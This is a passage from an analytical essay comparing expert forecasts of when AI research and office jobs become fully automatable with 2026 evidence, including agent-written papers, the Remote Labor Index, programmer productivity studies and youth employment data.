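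The agents' logs, which the team spent over a hundred hours reading, are better evidence. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own AI-generated reviews pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, the agents mostly added caveats to the paper. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

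Better software around the model might fix the budgeting. It is probably harder to teach an agent when to persist with a good idea, and a researcher who can't judge that can't do the job alone. Still, the 2023 respondents expected automating the job to take 19 years, and after three years agents were already producing complete, though bad, papers.

### Is the job fully automatable?

The first argument for a generous answer is the speed of AI development. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. By Anthropic's own index, which relies partly on ratings by its model Claude, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and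 development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that there are no clear bottlenecks ahead. By simple extrapolation, he writes, AI systems may be less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which they develop their own successors. Agents might not need good judgement to get there. If experiments are cheap and success is easy to measure, thousands of agents could try many mediocre ideas and keep those that work.

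But AI can roughly double the speed of research while people still do half of the work. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows why:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the work that AI speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes, and $S$ is the overall speed-up. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1.98. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a job that is only half automated. The estimate is also uncertain, because the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

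Research projects consist of many tasks. If a project needed five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and agents had a 46% chance of success on each, they would complete all five only 2% of the time ($0.46^5 \approx 0.02$). This estimate is too pessimistic because agents can notice some failures and try again, but it shows why agents that succeed at half of the tasks are still far from being able to do the whole job.

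However, not every human decision should count as evidence that AI can't do the job. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If the engineer's approval is only a safety precaution, it is a choice about adoption, which survey respondents were told to ignore. The missing research judgement does count, because the work is worse without it.

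The evidence on cost is incomplete. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, on top of the researcher's pay. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them. So the agents may well be worth their price as assistants, especially as OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. These figures don't show what a research team made up only of machines would cost, or how good its work would be.

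AI researcher was therefore not a fully automatable job at the ten-year mark in June 2026, and it still isn't in December, mainly because AI doesn't meet the "unaided" and "better" parts of the definition. The median answer of 0% for ten years was correct, but the median of 1% for twenty years, which runs to 2036, already looks far too low.

### Why the forecast was so late

Respondents may have expected AI research to last longest because they were judging their own work. People know the difficulties of their own job in detail, and may not like to think that a machine could do it. The surveys don't allow a proper test of this, because they include no forecasts about AI researchers from people outside the field. Professional pride also can't easily explain the 22-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts, since it presumably didn't fall sharply in fourteen months.

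In 2023 this was also the question respondents skipped most, though 90.3% answered it. Those who skipped it may have found it uncomfortable or hard. The missing answers can't have changed the median much. Even if everyone who skipped the question had an early date in mind, including them would only have moved the median to about the 45th percentile of the answers given.

Respondents may instead have thought that AI research requires general intelligence and so would be among the last jobs automated. This fits the jobs they named in 2023 as among the last to go. But in that case, they should have given AI research about the same date as machines that outperform people at every task, and they gave it a later one.

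Of the possible explanations for the late date, only the wording of the question has experimental evidence, because the two framings used in 2016 produced different dates. Asking about an occupation rather than about tasks may also have made the forecast date later, although nobody randomised that comparison for AI research. The wording can't explain why AI researcher came last of the four jobs, because it did so in both framings. The ranking may partly reflect good judgement about research, since a researcher needs to decide which ideas to pursue and recognise when a result is wrong, and the agents of 2026 are weakest at both.

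## Office work that the four-job list left out

AI researcher is the only desk job of the four, and few people have it. AI Impacts chose the four occupations in 2016 and kept them in 2022 so that it could compare the answers. As a result, neither survey has a dated forecast for programmers, translators, writers, clerks or call-centre staff, although language models are used most for work like theirs.

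The surveys do include forecasts for a few of these workers' tasks and a question about which occupations would be among the last to be automated.

### Telephone banking, translation and simple code

For each task, respondents estimated when a leading lab would first be able to build a suitable system in a year or less. In the essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what AI could do by 2023. The last column of the table updates that comparison to late 2026.

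| Task | Standard | 2016 median | 2022 median | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | Concise, readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort, from a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Translation | About as good as an untrained person fluent in both languages, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 2023 | 2027 | Almost certainly |
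| Telephone banking | As good as human operators, including for one-off requests, and no more annoying to customers | 2022 | 2027 | Probably, but hard to confirm |

Alexander's 2023 judgment that AI had not met the standard for translation would be hard to defend now. The standard is a bilingual person with no training, and current models translate most kinds of text between major languages better than that. Telephone banking is less clear, because the standard includes handling unusual requests without trying the caller's patience. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the cuts because it still needed the staff. This is weak evidence about what a leading lab could build today, because it comes from one bank with an older system.

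The Python forecast is the strangest of the three because the 2022 respondents gave a date four years after AI had met the standard. AI Impacts had kept tasks that AI could already do so that the questions stayed the same, and respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. Alexander checked this explanation against five other tasks that ChatGPT became the first system to manage a few months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those tasks were four to ten years, so the assumption can't explain the whole error.

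Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, whatever the current year. This fits the forecasts for telephone banking, which went from six years away in 2016 to five in 2022, but not those for Python, which went from ten years away to three.

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprisingly little effect on these dates. In the fixed-probabilities answers, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast for telephone banking moved 1.2 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, Python 2.5 years and translation 2.7 years. The confidence intervals for all three changes include zero. The date for AI researcher moved much further, but a five-year forecast can't move earlier by as many years as a longer one.

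None of these tasks is a good substitute for an occupation. Sorting a list is a first-year programming exercise. For writers, the survey asked about a good school history essay and a *New York Times* bestseller, and most paid writing is somewhere between the two. Telephone banking comes closest to a whole job, but its outcome is the hardest to judge.

### The jobs that respondents expected to last

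The 2023 respondents named "Computer and Mathematical" work most often as among the last to be automated, with 91 answers. Management came fourth with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media fifth with 39.

These answers don't show that 91 experts considered programmers safe from automation. The categories come from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which puts mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists in the same group as programmers. Respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, and some of the 91 may have written that occupation down again. Ninety-one is also a small number compared with the 774 people who answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) in the same block.

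The most common answer was a group that includes programming, which has since become one of the occupations AI has changed most. One reason is that a computer can run and test code, which makes it easier for models to learn from their mistakes. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website with secure payments from a specification, with no further human input. Agents can now handle projects of that size.

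Two studies from 2026 measured how much more programmers produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reverted did not rise, so the extra changes weren't just broken code. But a developer with a target to meet can split one change into two, and firms don't revert changes just for being unnecessary.

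The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether the extra code reached users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, applied earlier to AI research, gives a rough idea of why. If coding were about 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and getting it approved. This is only an illustration, since the 180% increase in coding speed is the top of a range, but it suggests that much of the work is still done at human speed. In both studies people were working with AI, so neither tested whether a machine could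 do a programmer's job unaided.

### Whole projects

A more direct test is to give an agent a complete piece of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had done, in fields such as graphic design, video, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files needed, and the freelancer's finished product.

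The agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass. Projects get no partial credit, so a video with good animation but no sound fails if the client asked for sound.

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files or incomplete work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points either way, much less than the rise since October 2025.

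This index is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI is getting better at the office work clients actually buy. The projects are long, people judge the results, and most of the work can't be checked by running a program. But the index covers only part of a freelancer's occupation. It leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and someone had already turned a vague wish into a written brief. AI work also passes if it is at least as good as a human's, while the survey's definition requires it to be better.

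An agent that fails most of the time can still save money. Suppose a client tries it first on a $200 project, spends $40 of their own time checking the result, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. At a 41.3% success rate, the average cost is

$$40 + 0.587 \times 200 \approx 157$$

dollars, plus the cost of running the agent. The client would save money if the agent cost less than $43 a project, and freelancers would lose four projects in ten. Yet their job would not be fully automatable, because the client still has to find the failures and still needs someone to do those projects.

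### Why good results on tasks don't add up to a job

Suppose a job consists of 20 steps, and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes the job without an error is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To finish 90% of jobs without an error, a system would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A system can score almost perfectly on a test of single tasks and still fail most whole jobs.

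Real steps aren't independent, though, and errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs. If the system makes no mistakes in half of the jobs and gets 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes 56% of jobs without an error. Early mistakes can also spoil later steps, as when a clerk enters the wrong customer number and every later letter goes to the wrong address. These later errors don't reduce the number of error-free jobs, since the job had already failed, but they make the failure worse.

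Checking makes a larger difference. Suppose the system reviews each step, catches a share $c$ of its errors and tries those steps once more, with the same 95% chance of success. If it never rejects correct work, the chance of getting a step right becomes

$$p' = 0.95 + 0.05 \times c \times 0.95$$

| Share of errors caught | Chance of completing all 20 steps without an error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
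| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 100% | 95% |

For an agent, noticing errors matters about as much as avoiding them. This helps explain why agents have improved so quickly at programming, where tests catch many errors automatically. It is harder to check whether a translated contract has the right tone or whether a report answers the manager's real question. A model that misunderstood the request may misunderstand it again when checking its work. A human reviewer can solve this, but then the machine isn't working unaided.

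People make mistakes too, and the survey's definition doesn't require perfection. A clerk who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step jobs without an error, so a machine needs to beat 82%.

The sum also leaves out any work that isn't on the list of steps. For example, an office worker notices that a request makes no sense, remembers what a client disliked last year and decides which of six tasks can wait. Tests rarely include this work because it is hard to write down and grade. It gives respondents some reason to expect whole jobs to be automated later than tasks, but it hardly justifies the gap of many decades between their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

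### What has happened to employment

If AI were taking over office jobs, the effect would probably appear first among new workers, whose tasks are often the simplest and best defined. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found such a pattern in US payroll records. According to the summary by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect.

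The cause is in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so young programmers would have had a hard time even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firms, since a firm's general troubles should affect both staff who are exposed to AI and those who aren't. But a firm short of money may well stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring receptionists.

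Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If firms were replacing young staff with AI, those that had adopted it should have cut more. This is the strongest evidence against a simple AI explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because employees can use chatbots on their own, and a firm that expects to use AI later might delay hiring.

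Broader figures show less change. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of US occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, was broadly stable. This is compatible with a fall in employment among young workers, who are a small part of the workforce. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Karger and colleagues conclude that some groups may already be affected, but that the effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from normal fluctuations.

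All of these studies appeared by March 2026. In October 2025 the best agent still failed more than 97% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the studies can't show how the models of late 2026 are affecting employment.

Even perfect employment data would not show whether a job is fully automatable. If AI lets each programmer produce 30% more and customers want no more software than before, a team of ten can shrink to eight, although no machine can do a programmer's job. If cheaper software leads customers to order twice as much, employment rises instead. Jobs can also disappear because of a recession or a move abroad.

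Steady employment is equally ambiguous, since a bank might keep its call centre staff for years after a machine could do their work better and more cheaply.

### Will capability or organisations set the pace?

Some AI company leaders expect machines to take over whole jobs soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear even as AI creates unprecedented wealth. In this view, the parts of a job that AI can't yet do are tasks for the next models to learn. Someone with this view would have expected the Remote Labor Index to rise as it did, from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

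Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A firm has to redesign its procedures, decide who is responsible for errors and retrain its staff before it gains much from a better model. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

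Many economists hold a similar view about the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, yet their economic forecasts stayed close to historical trends. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use.

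That survey also comes close to giving the missing forecast for office jobs. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, but it also includes robots that can help in any home or factory, so the chance for the office jobs alone should be higher. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Fable 5.2's score in November 2026 suggests that AI is already close to that level, although the index covers much more than software.

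The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the claim that organisations adapt slowly is about adoption. It could be correct even if every office job became fully automatable next year. The disagreement about automatability is over the chasm. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a strong version of the chasm, because people judge the projects and scores have risen very fast. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are evidence for the chasm, since even the best models met the employee standard on none of the tasks. Clear briefs may explain much of the difference between these results. If so, clerks and translators who work from precise instructions are closer to being automatable than the managers who write those instructions.
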